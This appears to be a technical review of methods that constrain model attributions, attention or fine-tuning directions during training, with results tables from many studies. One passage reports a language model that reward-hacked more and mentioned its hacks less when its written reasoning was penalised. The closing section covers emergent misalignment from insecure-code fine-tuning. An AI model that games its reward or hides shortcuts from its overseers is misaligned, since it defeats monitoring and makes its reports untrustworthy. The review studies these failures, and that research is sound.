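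A person who can explain which inputs matter is often as hard to find as labels. Vukadin, Šilić and Delač (2025), in *Large Language Models as Attribution Regularizers for Efficient Model Training*, get the knowledge from a language model instead. They give it a description of the task and of each feature, and it returns a score from −10 to 10 for how strongly the feature should push the prediction up or down. It sees no examples from the dataset. The average of five such answers forms a vector s, and a small model then trains on

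(1/n) Σᵢ [ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + γ × MSE( a(xᵢ)/‖a(xᵢ)‖, s/‖s‖ ) ]

where a(x) is the input gradient, MSE is the mean squared difference and γ, the penalty weight, is 100. Dividing each vector by its length means that only the relative sizes and signs of the scores matter.

They tested this on ten public datasets, mostly medical or financial, with 1, 5 or 10 training examples per class and 20 repetitions. The small models were logistic regression and a network with one hidden layer, and the scores came from Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash or GPT-4o-mini, all of them weak by the standards of late 2026. Averaging their results over the ten tasks gives the following AUCs, with Gemini as the language model:

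| Method | 1 per class | 5 per class | 10 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| TabPFN | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| FeatLLM | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Logistic regression with language-model scores | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

TabPFN is a network pre-trained on millions of artificial tables. FeatLLM has a language model write rules that turn the original features into yes-or-no ones, so it draws on a language model's knowledge, as the constraint does. The constraint raised the AUC of logistic regression by 0.17 with one example per class, 0.11 with five and 0.07 with ten. These large gains shrink with more data, as the theory predicts. With Gemini's scores, the improvement was statistically significant in 28 of the 30 combinations of task and sample size.

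### How much the labels contribute

On several tasks, however, the constrained model hardly learned anything from additional examples.

| Task | Ordinary, 1 per class | Ordinary, 10 per class | Constrained, 1 | Constrained, 5 | Constrained, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body fat | 0.627 | 0.844 | 0.896 | 0.902 | 0.902 |
| Diabetes | 0.539 | 0.738 | 0.789 | 0.798 | 0.796 |
| Liver disease | 0.543 | 0.674 | 0.734 | 0.737 | 0.739 |
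| Breast cancer recurrence | 0.551 | 0.616 | 0.739 | 0.747 | 0.742 |
| Income | 0.589 | 0.810 | 0.670 | 0.815 | 0.852 |

With the constraint, it also mattered little which examples the model was trained on. For body fat, with one example per class, the standard deviation of the AUC across repetitions was 0.224 for ordinary logistic regression and 0.008 with the constraint.

The loss suggests why. In logistic regression, the input gradient is the weight vector w multiplied by a positive number that depends on the example. Dividing the gradient by its length removes that number, so the constraint applies to every example in the same way and pulls the direction of w towards that of s. With ten features and γ = 100, turning w by 30° away from s adds about 2.7 to the loss, whereas a model that gives every example a probability of 50% has an ordinary loss of only 0.69. The labels can therefore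 change the direction of w only a little. They can still change its length and the intercept, but these don't affect how the model ranks people, which is all that AUC measures. If the penalty were overwhelming, the model would have the same AUC as the language model's scores alone, whatever the labels were.

The penalty has a weaker effect when there are more features, because it averages over them. This may be why performance on the income task, where each of the many categories counts as a separate feature, still improved a great deal with more examples.

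In a further experiment, Vukadin and colleagues distorted the training data of seven medical tasks. In a diabetes survey, for example, they removed all women with diabetes and all men without it, so that sex predicted the label perfectly. On undistorted test data, ordinary logistic regression scored 0.622 and TabPFN 0.501, while the constrained model scored 0.790. The constraint therefore gave impressive protection against the shortcut, but the same model had scored about the same, 0.785, when trained on ten undistorted examples per class. This also suggests that the model learns little from the training labels, whether or not the data are distorted.

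An easy control would measure how much the labels contribute. One could set w equal to s, use no labels, and subtract the resulting AUC from the constrained model's AUC. Vukadin and colleagues do not report this comparison. Their test of different penalty weights gives some indirect evidence that the labels do add something, since the AUC peaked at around γ = 100 and fell substantially above 250. If the scores alone were responsible for the results, a stronger penalty should not have lowered the AUC, unless it made training unstable.

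Other work makes it plausible that the scores could do well alone. *Do You Even Need More Data?* (2026) tested five language models on 32 tabular tasks without labelled examples. All but the smallest did about as well as a recent version of TabPFN with 16 labelled examples. The models may have been trained on well-known public datasets, but a check for memorisation flagged only 2 of the 24 older datasets. A label-free comparison can also use more than one score per feature. In *LLM Empowered Prototype Learning for Zero and Few-Shot Tasks on Tabular Data* (2025), a language model supplies each feature's importance and its typical values for each class, so a new case can be assigned to the class it most resembles.

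The constraint is still useful because it transfers a language model's general knowledge to a small model that takes little compute to run and is easy to inspect, which a hospital might want. But the gain then comes mostly from this transfer, so it is weaker evidence about whether constraining attributions helps a model learn from its own data.

### Noisy and wrong scores

The value of such a constraint depends on the quality of the scores. Vukadin and colleagues mixed GPT-4o-mini's scores with random ones:

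s_noisy = (1 − ε)s + ε × s_random

The constrained models still beat ordinary ones when the share of noise, ε, was 0.6, but did worse when it was higher. This serves as a random-annotation control, which the method passes because purely random scores do not help.

The tolerance of noise is less remarkable than it sounds, because a mixture with ε = 0.6 still has a correlation of about 0.55 with the original scores if the random scores are unrelated to them and of similar size. Random errors also tend to cancel across features, whereas a language model that is wrong about an important feature would repeat the error in all five of its answers.

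Such mistakes can make a constrained model perform worse than an unconstrained one, and the effect depends on which language model supplies the scores. In predicting which bank customers would open a term deposit, logistic regression trained on ten examples per class reached an AUC of 0.860 with Gemini's scores, 0.647 with Llama's and 0.667 with no constraint. In predicting whether the price of electricity would rise or fall, Gemini's scores raised the AUC from 0.515 to 0.668 with one example per class. With ten, the AUC was 0.684 with Gemini's scores, 0.726 with no constraint and 0.741 with GPT-4o-mini's scores. The constrained model could not use the additional labels to correct the errors in Gemini's scores.

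This is the pattern in the last column of the regression example, and a fixed γ makes it worse. The loss averages over the examples, so a penalty with γ = 100 has as much weight with 1,000 labels as with 10. Dividing γ by the number of examples would reduce the penalty's influence as labels are added, just as a prior belief has less influence in Bayesian statistics as data accumulate. A few labelled examples held back from training could also reveal that the scores are poor, but with only one example per class, none can be held back.

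### Constraining predictions for myeloma patients

The loss can also include domain knowledge without using attributions. In *Interpretable Multiple Myeloma Prognosis with Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership Data*, Rachidi, Bozorgpanah and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict whether patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, would die within five years. Their records covered 812 patients from Helsinki University Hospital and included age and 17 laboratory measurements. They added a penalty that grows as the network's predictions diverge from those of a logistic regression that uses only age and lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme in the blood.

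Accuracy on the 122 test patients was 0.689 without the penalty and 0.721 with the best of eight penalty weights. The difference is four patients, which is no evidence of a real improvement when it comes from the best of eight results. The simple logistic regression scored 0.697 by itself. It was also trained on 122 patients who were not in the network's training data, so even a real improvement might have come from the extra data rather than the form of the penalty.

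The penalty changed the attributions, even though its formula does not include them. Age and LDH ranked second and third by average SHAP value in the ordinary network, and first and second at every penalty weight.

An alternative penalty pulled each prediction towards the average outcome for patients at the same disease stage, and it lowered accuracy at most settings. The stages come from an established clinical system, so the knowledge behind the penalty was sound but too coarse for the task. Nearly three quarters of the patients were at stage 2, where 55% died within five years, and the penalty pushed the network to give all of them roughly the same risk.

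## Meeting the constraint without changing the reliance

In the myeloma experiment, a penalty on predictions changed the attributions as a side effect. An attribution constraint instead acts on the attributions directly, and Ross and colleagues infer that the model's behaviour will change accordingly if the attributions describe it faithfully.

The inference can fail even when the attribution method describes ordinary networks well, because penalising the method's scores in training can make it unreliable. Training minimises the total loss, which can lead to parameters that the method describes poorly. Work since 2019 has shown that attributions can change greatly while a model's predictions stay nearly the same.

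A model can meet the constraint and still rely on the shortcut if its output is flat only near the training examples, if the shortcut affects the output through a part of the network that the attribution leaves out, or if unmasked inputs carry the same information.

### Flat only at the training examples

Suppose that x₂ records whether an X-ray has a hospital tag, so it is 0 or 1 in every training example. Suppose also that the network's output contains the term v × g(x₂), where

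g(x₂) = 3x₂² − 2x₂³

This curve rises from 0 at x₂ = 0 to 1 at x₂ = 1, but its derivative, 6x₂(1 − x₂), is 0 at both ends. A penalty on input gradients is therefore 0 for every v, although adding the tag changes the output by v. Saturation has the same effect and can arise in ordinary training. Here, however, the penalty itself favours the curve, because a straight line, v × x₂, would make the same predictions on the training data but add a penalty of λv² per example. Integrated gradients with a reference of 0 would give the tag a score of v for both the curve and the line.

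Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, produced this failure in a small network that classified points in a plane and was supposed to ignore their vertical coordinate. When they trained it with a gradient penalty, the boundary between the classes ran almost vertically near each training point but curved elsewhere, so moving a point up or down could still change its predicted class. The boundary became straight only when they added strong weight decay.

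They explain this with Gaussian processes, which are random functions whose smoothness depends on a number called the length scale. Knowing that the slope is zero at a training point restricts the function only nearby. For a function with a variance of 1, the standard deviation of the change in its value is:

| Distance from the training point, in length scales | Slope unknown | Slope known to be 0 |
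|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.29 |

At a distance of two length scales, the zero slope has almost no effect. A longer length scale would extend its effect, but using weight decay to get one smooths the whole function, including its response to the inputs that should matter. Heo and colleagues conclude that gradient penalties need strong smoothing to work everywhere, and that this smoothing reduces accuracy. Their experiments are better evidence for this than their theorem, because its proof multiplies inequalities by coefficients that can be negative, which would reverse them.

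### Outside the part that the attribution covers

In each layer of a transformer, every word's representation takes in information from other words, in proportions that the attention weights determine. By the top layer, the representation of "film" may contain a good deal of information about the director's name, so high attention to "film" in that layer does not mean that the prediction depends on that word alone.

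Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested whether this matters in practice. They trained a language model, BigBird-RoBERTa, to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The explanation loss compared the model's attributions with a rationale, the words that justify the label, which they obtained with a heuristic. They guided one of three attributions at a time:

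- **Top-layer attention** uses the attention weights of the last layer only.
- **Attention rollout** combines the attention weights of all layers.
- **Input × gradient** multiplies each input by its gradient.

They then checked the trained models with attribution methods not used in training. Two of these, ALTI and DecompX, trace information through the whole network but take too much time and memory to use during training. The measure of agreement was AUC, here the chance that a word from the rationale scores higher than a word outside it.

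The first set of models minimised the usual weighted sum of the two losses. The second set had to meet a strict limit b, close to the lowest explanation loss that training could reach:

minimise L_cls(θ) subject to L_expl(θ) ≤ b

The table gives AUC and F1 as percentages, averaged over 15 runs. The first column of numbers shows the guided attribution's AUC after ordinary training and after guidance. The last column shows the average F1 over four other review collections (Movies, Yelp, IMDB and Amazon).

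| Training | AUC, guided attribution | AUC, ALTI | AUC, DecompX | F1, original domain | F1, new domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 59.0 | 57.5 | 94.4 | 90.1 |
| Penalty, top-layer attention | 35.6 → 78.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 94.3 | 91.0 |
| Penalty, rollout | 27.9 → 28.7 | 60.2 | 57.4 | 94.1 | 90.9 |
| Penalty, input × gradient | 50.7 → 53.8 | 61.7 | 57.6 | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| Strict limit, top-layer attention | 35.6 → 87.6 | 68.3 | 56.8 | 94.5 | 89.8 |
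| Strict limit, rollout | 27.9 → 89.1 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 91.1 | 88.1 |
| Strict limit, input × gradient | 50.7 → 81.5 | 74.8 | 64.8 | 91.6 | 82.0 |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that models trained with a penalty on top-layer attention met the constraint in that layer, while the lower layers went on using words outside the rationale. This is not visible from the guided attribution and F1 scores alone, because agreement with the rationales more than doubled and F1 on new domains rose by 0.9 percentage points. But agreement hardly changed when measured with DecompX, and it rose by only 5.5 points with ALTI. ALTI includes the top layer, so part of that rise may reflect the change there. When the researchers examined the layers one by one, agreement had improved only in the top one.

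The small gain in F1 therefore probably has another cause. Much of it came from fewer bad runs. On the Movies data, the standard deviation between runs fell from 4.4 to 2.4 points. Training with random rationales, much as Shrestha and colleagues used random regions for questions about pictures, would show whether the content of the rationales contributed at all.

When the ordinary penalty guided rollout or input × gradient, it barely changed even the guided attribution. Ferreira and colleagues had chosen the training settings by classification performance, which favours settings that leave the explanation loss high. Under the strict limit, guiding rollout changed the network throughout. The DecompX score rose from 57.5 to 81.3, and agreement improved in the lower layers too. But F1 fell by about three points on the original domain and about two on the new ones. Guiding input × gradient hurt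 performance more. F1 on the Movies data fell from 91.0 to 75.8 and varied widely between runs.

So the models that most clearly relied more on the rationales did worse on new domains. This does not prove that moderate reliance is harmful, because the limit was close to the lowest value training could reach. Ferreira and colleagues suggest studying how much agreement is desirable. They used one pre-trained model and one task, and they inferred reliance from attributions. Deleting words and recording how the predictions changed would have tested reliance more directly.

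### The same shortcut in unmasked inputs

Suppose the two-feature example has a third input, x₃, that always equals the masked shortcut x₂ but lies outside the mask. A model with weights (0, 0, 1) fits the training data perfectly and has a penalty of 0 at every λ. If the shortcut becomes random noise, the model's error is 2, the same as with no penalty. The attributions are faithful, since the model ignores x₂. But ignoring the masked input doesn't mean ignoring the shortcut, which the model still uses through x₃. Viviano and colleagues warned of the same problem with shortcuts inside the relevant region of an image.

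The skin-lesion photographs may contain such a copy. Heo and colleagues note that the pictures with coloured patches also show the lesion at a consistently smaller scale. All these lesions are benign, so scale also predicts the label, but the mask covers only the patch. The ordinary network correctly classified 96.5% of the benign lesions with patches, and every method meant to reduce reliance on the patch correctly classified at least 97.8%. Heo and colleagues think these images are easier to classify even without the patch, but a network that had switched from the patch to the scale would produce the same result.

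Removing one shortcut can even strengthen another. *MiMu* (2025), which proposes a method for transformers with several shortcuts, cites earlier work that found this.

### Training on altered inputs

Heo and colleagues propose to train directly for the behaviour that the mask describes: the prediction should stay correct when the irrelevant inputs change. With A as the annotation mask, their loss for one example is

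ℓ(f(x), y) + α × max over ε of ℓ(f(x + ε × A), y)

where each entry of ε lies between −κ and κ, and α sets the weight of the second term. In the hospital-tag example, κ = 1 is enough to add or remove the tag, so the loss rises whenever this makes the prediction worse. The flat ends of the curve no longer help.

Finding the worst alteration exactly is usually too hard, so they tried three approximations. The simplest replaces the maximum with an average over random noise. The second searches for a bad alteration by taking repeated gradient steps that raise the loss. The third, interval propagation, carries the range of possible values through the network layer by layer and trains against the worst output in the resulting range. This covers every allowed alteration but works poorly for large networks.

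In the theoretical analysis, the bound on how much the output can change depends on how far an input can be from one on which training has reached a low loss. If training succeeds over the whole range of the irrelevant inputs, both that distance and the bound are 0. The function does not need to be smooth in its other inputs.

The weakness appears when many inputs are irrelevant. Suppose D shortcut inputs all equal the target, and one relevant input equals the target plus an error of variance 1/K. With independent noise of variance 1 added to each shortcut input, a linear model places a total weight of D/(D + K) on the shortcut. For K = 10, this is 0.09 with one shortcut input, 0.50 with ten and 0.99 with a thousand. The weight grows because the model can average over the shortcut inputs, which cancels the noise. If the noise shifted them all by the same amount, it would not cancel, and the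 total weight would stay at 0.09.

The experiments used three datasets with a standard accuracy measure. The decoy images show a handwritten digit beside a coloured area that gives away the label, and in the test images the colour belongs to a different digit. The plant images show healthy or diseased leaves, with the background as the shortcut. The skin images are those with coloured patches. Worst-group accuracy, in per cent and averaged over three runs, was:

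| Training | Decoy digits | Plants | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Random noise | 19.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 |
| Worst-case search | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Interval propagation | 47.6 | 73.8 | 64.2 |
| Worst-case search and gradient penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |
| Interval propagation and gradient penalty | 95.0 | 80.1 | 65.2 |

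On the decoy digits, where half of each image is irrelevant, neither kind of method did well alone, but the combinations almost solved the task. The input gradients may explain this. The typical gradient on the decoy half was only 0.0023 with the gradient penalty, compared with 6.7 with interval propagation. But the ratio of the decoy-half gradient to the digit-half gradient was 0.26 with the penalty and 0.05 with interval propagation. The penalty had shrunk the network's response to the digit as well as to the decoy. A very small attribution on the masked inputs can therefore be misleading unless one compares it with the attribution on the other inputs.

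A test on six classes of ImageNet photographs also points to over-smoothing. The gradient penalty lowered accuracy from 96.4% to 88.3%, while worst-case search lowered it only to 93.8% and the combination to 94.6%. The combination had the best score on a measure that compares a network's sensitivity to noise in relevant and irrelevant regions (65.0, against 52.5 for the gradient penalty and 47.9 for ordinary training).

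Some of these tests favour the new method. The plant test replaced the background with a uniform colour, which is close to what the method trains for. For the decoy digits, the shortcut no longer worked in the validation images, so the researchers could choose settings using information that engineers often lack.

The worst-group figure for skin lesions also doesn't reflect a drop in accuracy on malignant lesions. With worst-case search and the gradient penalty, that accuracy fell from 79.6% to 70.4%, while accuracy on benign lesions without a patch rose from 55.9% to 69.6%. This is what one would expect if the network had treated a missing patch as a sign of cancer. Without that cue, it classifies more benign lesions without a patch correctly but misses more cancers, unless someone lowers the threshold for a positive result.

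More recent evidence also favours altering the inputs. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) planted shortcuts in small local regions, in the background and across the whole image. They found that whether training changed the model's behaviour or only its explanations depended strongly on the training objective. Using the human annotations to create altered training images gave the clearest gains, raising average accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points and increasing reliance on the foreground. This worked when the shortcut could be separated from the foreground, which is also necessary for drawing a useful mask.

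### A penalty on written reasoning

A related failure, which came to light in October 2026, involved reward hacking, where a model takes shortcuts that earn the training reward without doing the task as intended. While training a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, Google had accidentally let a penalty for these shortcuts act on the written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates the effect from a small training run that was not part of any production model.

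Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures showing that open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of hacking-related terms, fell by 61% during training. Over the same period, signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% applies to the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth.

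In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's view that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but it does not show that the penalty caused the additional hacking.

An attribution is calculated from the network with a fixed formula, and the network does not need it to make a prediction. Written reasoning is text that the model produces, and the answer that follows can depend on it. No formula ties the wording to the causes of the answer, so a model can learn to omit a cause without changing anything else about its strategy, whereas lowering an input gradient at least requires a change in the function near the training example. The Google case is analogous to attribution constraints because in both cases training penalises a sign of the unwanted behaviour instead of the behaviour itself, but these differences mean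 that it is not direct evidence about them.

### Tests for a real change

One way to test whether the reliance has changed is to compute an attribution that training did not use, as Ferreira and colleagues did with DecompX. This attribution should be able to detect reliance that the penalised one misses. For the hospital-tag curve, input × gradient would not help to check a gradient penalty, because both it and the gradient are 0 at the training examples, but integrated gradients would show the dependence. For a penalty on top-layer attention, the check has to cover the lower layers. Agreement between two methods is only moderate evidence, since both may miss the same reliance.

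A more direct test is to remove or alter the input itself and count how often the predictions change. Scrambling the tag would change the output by v in about half of cases, whatever the gradients are. The test should also apply the same alteration to a network trained without the penalty, because an edited image can disturb any network. The best alteration is one that training did not include, such as a real background from another photograph instead of a uniform colour.

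The same approach works for written reasoning. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) classifies reasoning as a shortcut if the answer is correct with a hint in the prompt and wrong without it. This definition does not depend on how the reasoning is worded, so a model cannot avoid the classification by not mentioning the hint.

Neither test is enough when an unmasked input carries the shortcut. In the model with weights (0, 0, 1), every reasonable attribution gives x₂ a score of 0, and scrambling x₂ does not change the model's output. Scrambling x₂ and x₃ together raises the error from 0 to 2, but an engineer would need to know about x₃ to try this. Testing on data from a setting where the shortcut fails, such as another hospital, can reveal the problem without that knowledge.

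## Constraints in language models

In text classification, a person can mark the words that justify a label, and training can push a model's attributions towards this rationale. Most studies guide attention rather than gradients. The forward pass already produces the attention weights, so the penalty needs no second differentiation. But attention in one layer only partly shows which words the model relies on, as Ferreira and colleagues found when they guided only the top layer of a transformer.

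### From a rationale to a training target

BERT and similar models split a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and add a special token whose final representation goes to the classifier. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, guide the attention from this special token to the rest of the text in the last layer. These weights add up to 1, so the target has to as well. The researchers give each token in the rationale a 1 and every other token a 0, then apply the softmax. In "I hate this movie", with only "hate" in the rationale, the target is e/(e + 3) ≈ 0.475 for "hate" and 0.175 for each of the other words. The loss is

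L = L_class + λ × D(attention, target)

where L_class is the classification loss and D measures how far apart the two patterns are, for example by their mean squared difference.

The target becomes weaker as texts get longer. In IMDb, one of the datasets Herrewijnen and colleagues used, film reviews have 489 tokens on average, 33 of them in the rationale. For a review of that length, the target is 0.0050 for a token in the rationale and 0.0018 for any other, so the whole rationale should receive only 16% of the attention. The squared difference also shrinks, to about 8 × 10⁻⁷ before training, whereas guessing between two classes gives a cross-entropy of 0.69. Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore rescaled the penalty to match the classification loss at the start of training, and then tuned λ.

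### Human rationales and random tokens

The study trained BERT and a later variant, DeBERTa, on long film reviews, short film-review snippets, hate speech and comments for or against a topic. As a control, the researchers replaced each rationale with an equal number of random tokens, taken from outside the rationale where possible. Shrestha and colleagues had used the same kind of control for questions about pictures. The table gives BERT's F1 on IMDb, averaged over five versions of D with three runs each:

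| Training reviews | No penalty | Human rationales | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| 200 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| 500 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| 1,472 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

With 200 or 500 reviews, random tokens produced most of the gain. The same was true when the models trained on 500 film reviews classified Yelp reviews of local businesses. There, F1 was 0.53 without a penalty, 0.76 with human rationales and 0.74 with random tokens. The baseline was also unstable, with a standard deviation in F1 of 0.16 across the three runs with 500 reviews, so the penalty may have helped partly by preventing bad runs.

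Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that the penalty acts as noise that makes it harder to memorise the training data. To test this, they shuffled the labels, so the models could learn only by memorising individual examples. Without a penalty, BERT began to overfit after about 100 training steps and DeBERTa after about 70. The penalised models did not, and their loss curves looked much the same whether the penalty used human rationales or random tokens.

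The penalty moved attention weights towards the rationales but barely changed SHAP scores. For DeBERTa trained on all the film-review snippets, one version of the penalty raised the chance that a rationale token got more attention than another token from 0.53 to 0.74. The same measure for SHAP scores went from 0.57 to 0.56. SHAP may have failed to detect a subtle change, but the result would also be expected if the penalty mostly rearranged the attention weights.

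Human rationales did matter when the data contained a shortcut. The researchers took 500 IMDb reviews and, in some of them, ended every sentence with an exclamation mark if the review was positive and a question mark if it was negative. They then tested the models on reviews with the punctuation reversed and on ordinary reviews. BERT's F1, averaged as before, was:

| Training reviews with the shortcut | Test reviews | No penalty | Human rationales | Random tokens |
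|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Reversed | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 25% | Ordinary | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 50% | Reversed | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| 50% | Ordinary | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 75% | Reversed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 75% | Ordinary | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

When three quarters of the training reviews had the punctuation shortcut, rationales raised BERT's F1 on ordinary reviews from 0.55 to 0.77, while random tokens raised it only to 0.60. The content of the rationales therefore helped BERT learn something about sentiment besides the punctuation. BERT still relied on the punctuation, however, and got almost every reversed review wrong, with an F1 near 0. Larger penalty weights improved the score on reversed reviews when half of the training data had the shortcut. DeBERTa relied less on the punctuation to begin with, but two pairs of rows in its results are identical to the last digit.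 This looks like a copying error, so BERT's results are the safer evidence.

### Whether informative rationales help more

Rationales might help only when they contain most of the information needed for the label. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, tested this on four small language models: BERT, the newer ModernBERT, and two generative models, Pythia and GPT-Neo. They turned six datasets into 14 tasks and trained each model three times per task with and without a penalty on last-layer attention.

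The penalty raised the average F1 in about half of the tasks: eight with ModernBERT, seven with Pythia, and six each with BERT and GPT-Neo. The improvement was consistent across runs in only 10 of the 56 combinations of model and task, half of them with BERT. In recognising arguments about topics that were not in the training data, BERT's F1 rose by 14%, from 0.69 to 0.79, close to its score of 0.82 on familiar topics. The other three models got worse on the same task, by 3% to 7%. ModernBERT had the largest relative gain, 22% on hate speech, but its F1 rose from 0.50 to only 0.61, still below BERT's score without a penalty.

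To measure how informative a rationale is, Kamp and colleagues used a standard quantity called sufficiency:

sufficiency = p(correct label | full text) − p(correct label | rationale alone)

In one example, a model gives a film review a 0.6 probability of being positive, but 0.8 when it sees only the words "the greatest family-oriented". The sufficiency is the first probability minus the second, or −0.2, and low values should indicate an informative rationale. Across datasets, lower sufficiency went with larger gains for BERT, but the correlation of −0.49 was based on only six data points (p = 0.33), and the other models showed little or no relationship.

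For individual texts, some models showed the opposite pattern, predicting correctly more often when sufficiency was high. Kamp and colleagues conclude that the measure reflects the influence of the surrounding words more than the strength of the rationale. But the formula itself produces part of this pattern, since a confident correct prediction on the full text raises both accuracy and sufficiency. In a two-class task, sufficiency can exceed 0.5 only if the prediction is correct and fall below −0.5 only if it is wrong. The study therefore gives no reliable way to predict which rationales will help. It also lacks a random-token control, so even BERT's gain on new topics may not come from the content of the rationales.

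### Targets from a larger language model

Human rationales are expensive, so *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) gets its targets from Llama-3-8B, a larger language model. The prompt describes the task and lists all the classes. The method hides random sets of words, records the probability that Llama gives to the correct class each time, and fits a linear model to predict a transformed version of this probability from the remaining words. The linear model's weights are the word scores.

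Listing the classes should draw attention to the words that separate similar ones. "Alarm" is a keyword for both setting an alarm and asking about one, so in a question about an existing alarm, "check" should score highest. The final targets combine these class-aware scores with LIME scores, also from Llama, and integrated gradients from a copy of the small model trained in the ordinary way. RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, then trains on

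L = L_class + β‖target − integrated gradients‖²

where β is the penalty weight. The tests used three datasets in which the model has to recognise what a user wants, from 64, 77 or 150 possible intents. For the adversarial versions, GPT-4o added keywords from another class to each sentence or swapped them in. With five training examples per class, accuracy in per cent was:

| Source of the targets | HWU64 | Adversarial | Banking77 | Adversarial | Clinc150 | Adversarial |
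|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 75.6 | 62.4 | 74.0 | 53.8 | 88.0 | 71.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 77.0 | 65.8 | 79.1 | 56.6 | 89.6 | 72.3 |
| LIME | 77.1 | 67.0 | 78.5 | 57.0 | 89.2 | 74.5 |
| Class-aware scores | 76.6 | 66.3 | 78.8 | 57.2 | 89.2 | 73.4 |
| All three | 79.1 | 70.6 | 78.6 | 58.1 | 89.7 | 74.7 |

The combination did best in five of the six columns. With all the Banking77 training data, it raised ordinary accuracy from 92.6% to 93.5% and adversarial accuracy from 70.3% to 85.0%.

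Integrated gradients alone produce much of the improvement on ordinary sentences, and on Banking77 they produce slightly more than the full method does. Those targets contain no knowledge from Llama, since they come from a model trained on the same labels. The gain may therefore come partly from regularisation, but there is no random-target control to check this. Llama's scores seem to matter more on the adversarial sentences, where integrated gradients alone reached only 77.9% with the full Banking77 data. However, that test favours the method because the keywords in the adversarial sentences came from the same class-aware scores. It is also not always clear that the original label is still right after the keywords are swapped.

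### From single predictions to generated text

All of these models make one prediction per text. A generative model predicts every token it writes, and each prediction can depend on every earlier token. A text of 2,000 tokens has about two million pairs of a prediction and an earlier token. Computing a separate input gradient for each prediction would take 2,000 backward passes, and penalizing those gradients would require differentiating them again. Summing the predictions before differentiating takes only one backward pass to compute the gradient, but the result no longer shows which input influenced which output.

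Longer inputs also spread the target attention over more tokens. With the softmax above, a 33-token rationale in a 100,000-token document would receive less than 0.1% of the attention.

The hardest problem may be deciding what the target should be. Annotators disagree about which words justify even a single label. On the hate-speech data, Kamp and colleagues found that, for all four models, a rationale made of every word that any annotator marked worked at least as well as one limited to the words that all of them marked. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that other words in a text could often justify the label equally well, and that words that are informative to a person may not be informative to a model. A generative model would need a rationale for every token, including punctuation. Recent work on larger models therefore often constrains internal features, as RR-ClArC does for images, rather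 than input tokens.

### Blocking a direction during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a language model to write insecure code can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) explains this as a shortcut. The prompt that generated the training examples asked for hidden flaws, so every example combines insecure code with the persona of someone acting in bad faith, and fine-tuning teaches the model both. In an earlier experiment, the same kind of code did not have this effect when the examples presented it as educational.

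Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, tackles such problems by projecting a concept's direction out of the network's activations, much as P-ClArC does, but while fine-tuning proceeds. The network can therefore adapt to the loss of the concept, but someone first has to identify the unwanted direction. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also object that the original model may have good uses for the concept. They would rather keep it and prevent fine-tuning from increasing the model's reliance on it. Their method, GRASP, works with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that freezes each weight matrix W and trains a small addition ΔW:

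1. Fine-tune the model as usual.
2. For each ΔW, find the unit vectors u and v that make uᵀΔWv as large as possible. The matrix uvᵀ is then the strongest single pattern in what fine-tuning changed.
3. Discard ΔW and fine-tune again from the original model, replacing every gradient G by G − (uᵀGv)uvᵀ.

If u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), the blocked pattern is the top right entry of the matrix. A gradient with rows (1, 4) and (2, 3) becomes one with rows (1, 0) and (2, 3), so that entry of W barely changes. GRASP restricts the weights directly, so it needs no attribution for any example.

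The strongest pattern is the shortcut only under certain assumptions. The shortcut must push the weights in the same direction in every example, and push hard, while the task spreads its influence over many directions. If the vectors u_S and v_S describe the true shortcut, then, apart from a noise term that shrinks with more data,

|u · u_S| × |v · v_S| ≥ 1 − 2m / (s√r)

where s is the average strength of the shortcut's push, m is the task's strength and r is the number of directions over which the task spreads. If m is half of s and r is 25, the match is at least 0.8. If r is 1, the bound is 0 and guarantees nothing. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues call this a feature, since the theorem then makes no claim about a shortcut. But step 2 always returns some direction, and for a simple task that direction could be the task itself, so a person still has to inspect it.

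Their first test used a coding model with 32 billion parameters. They counted misaligned answers among its coherent replies to eight general questions, each asked 100 times, and measured the task as the percentage of code completions that were insecure:

| Fine-tuning | Misaligned answers | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, directions from principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
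| CAFT, directions from a sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
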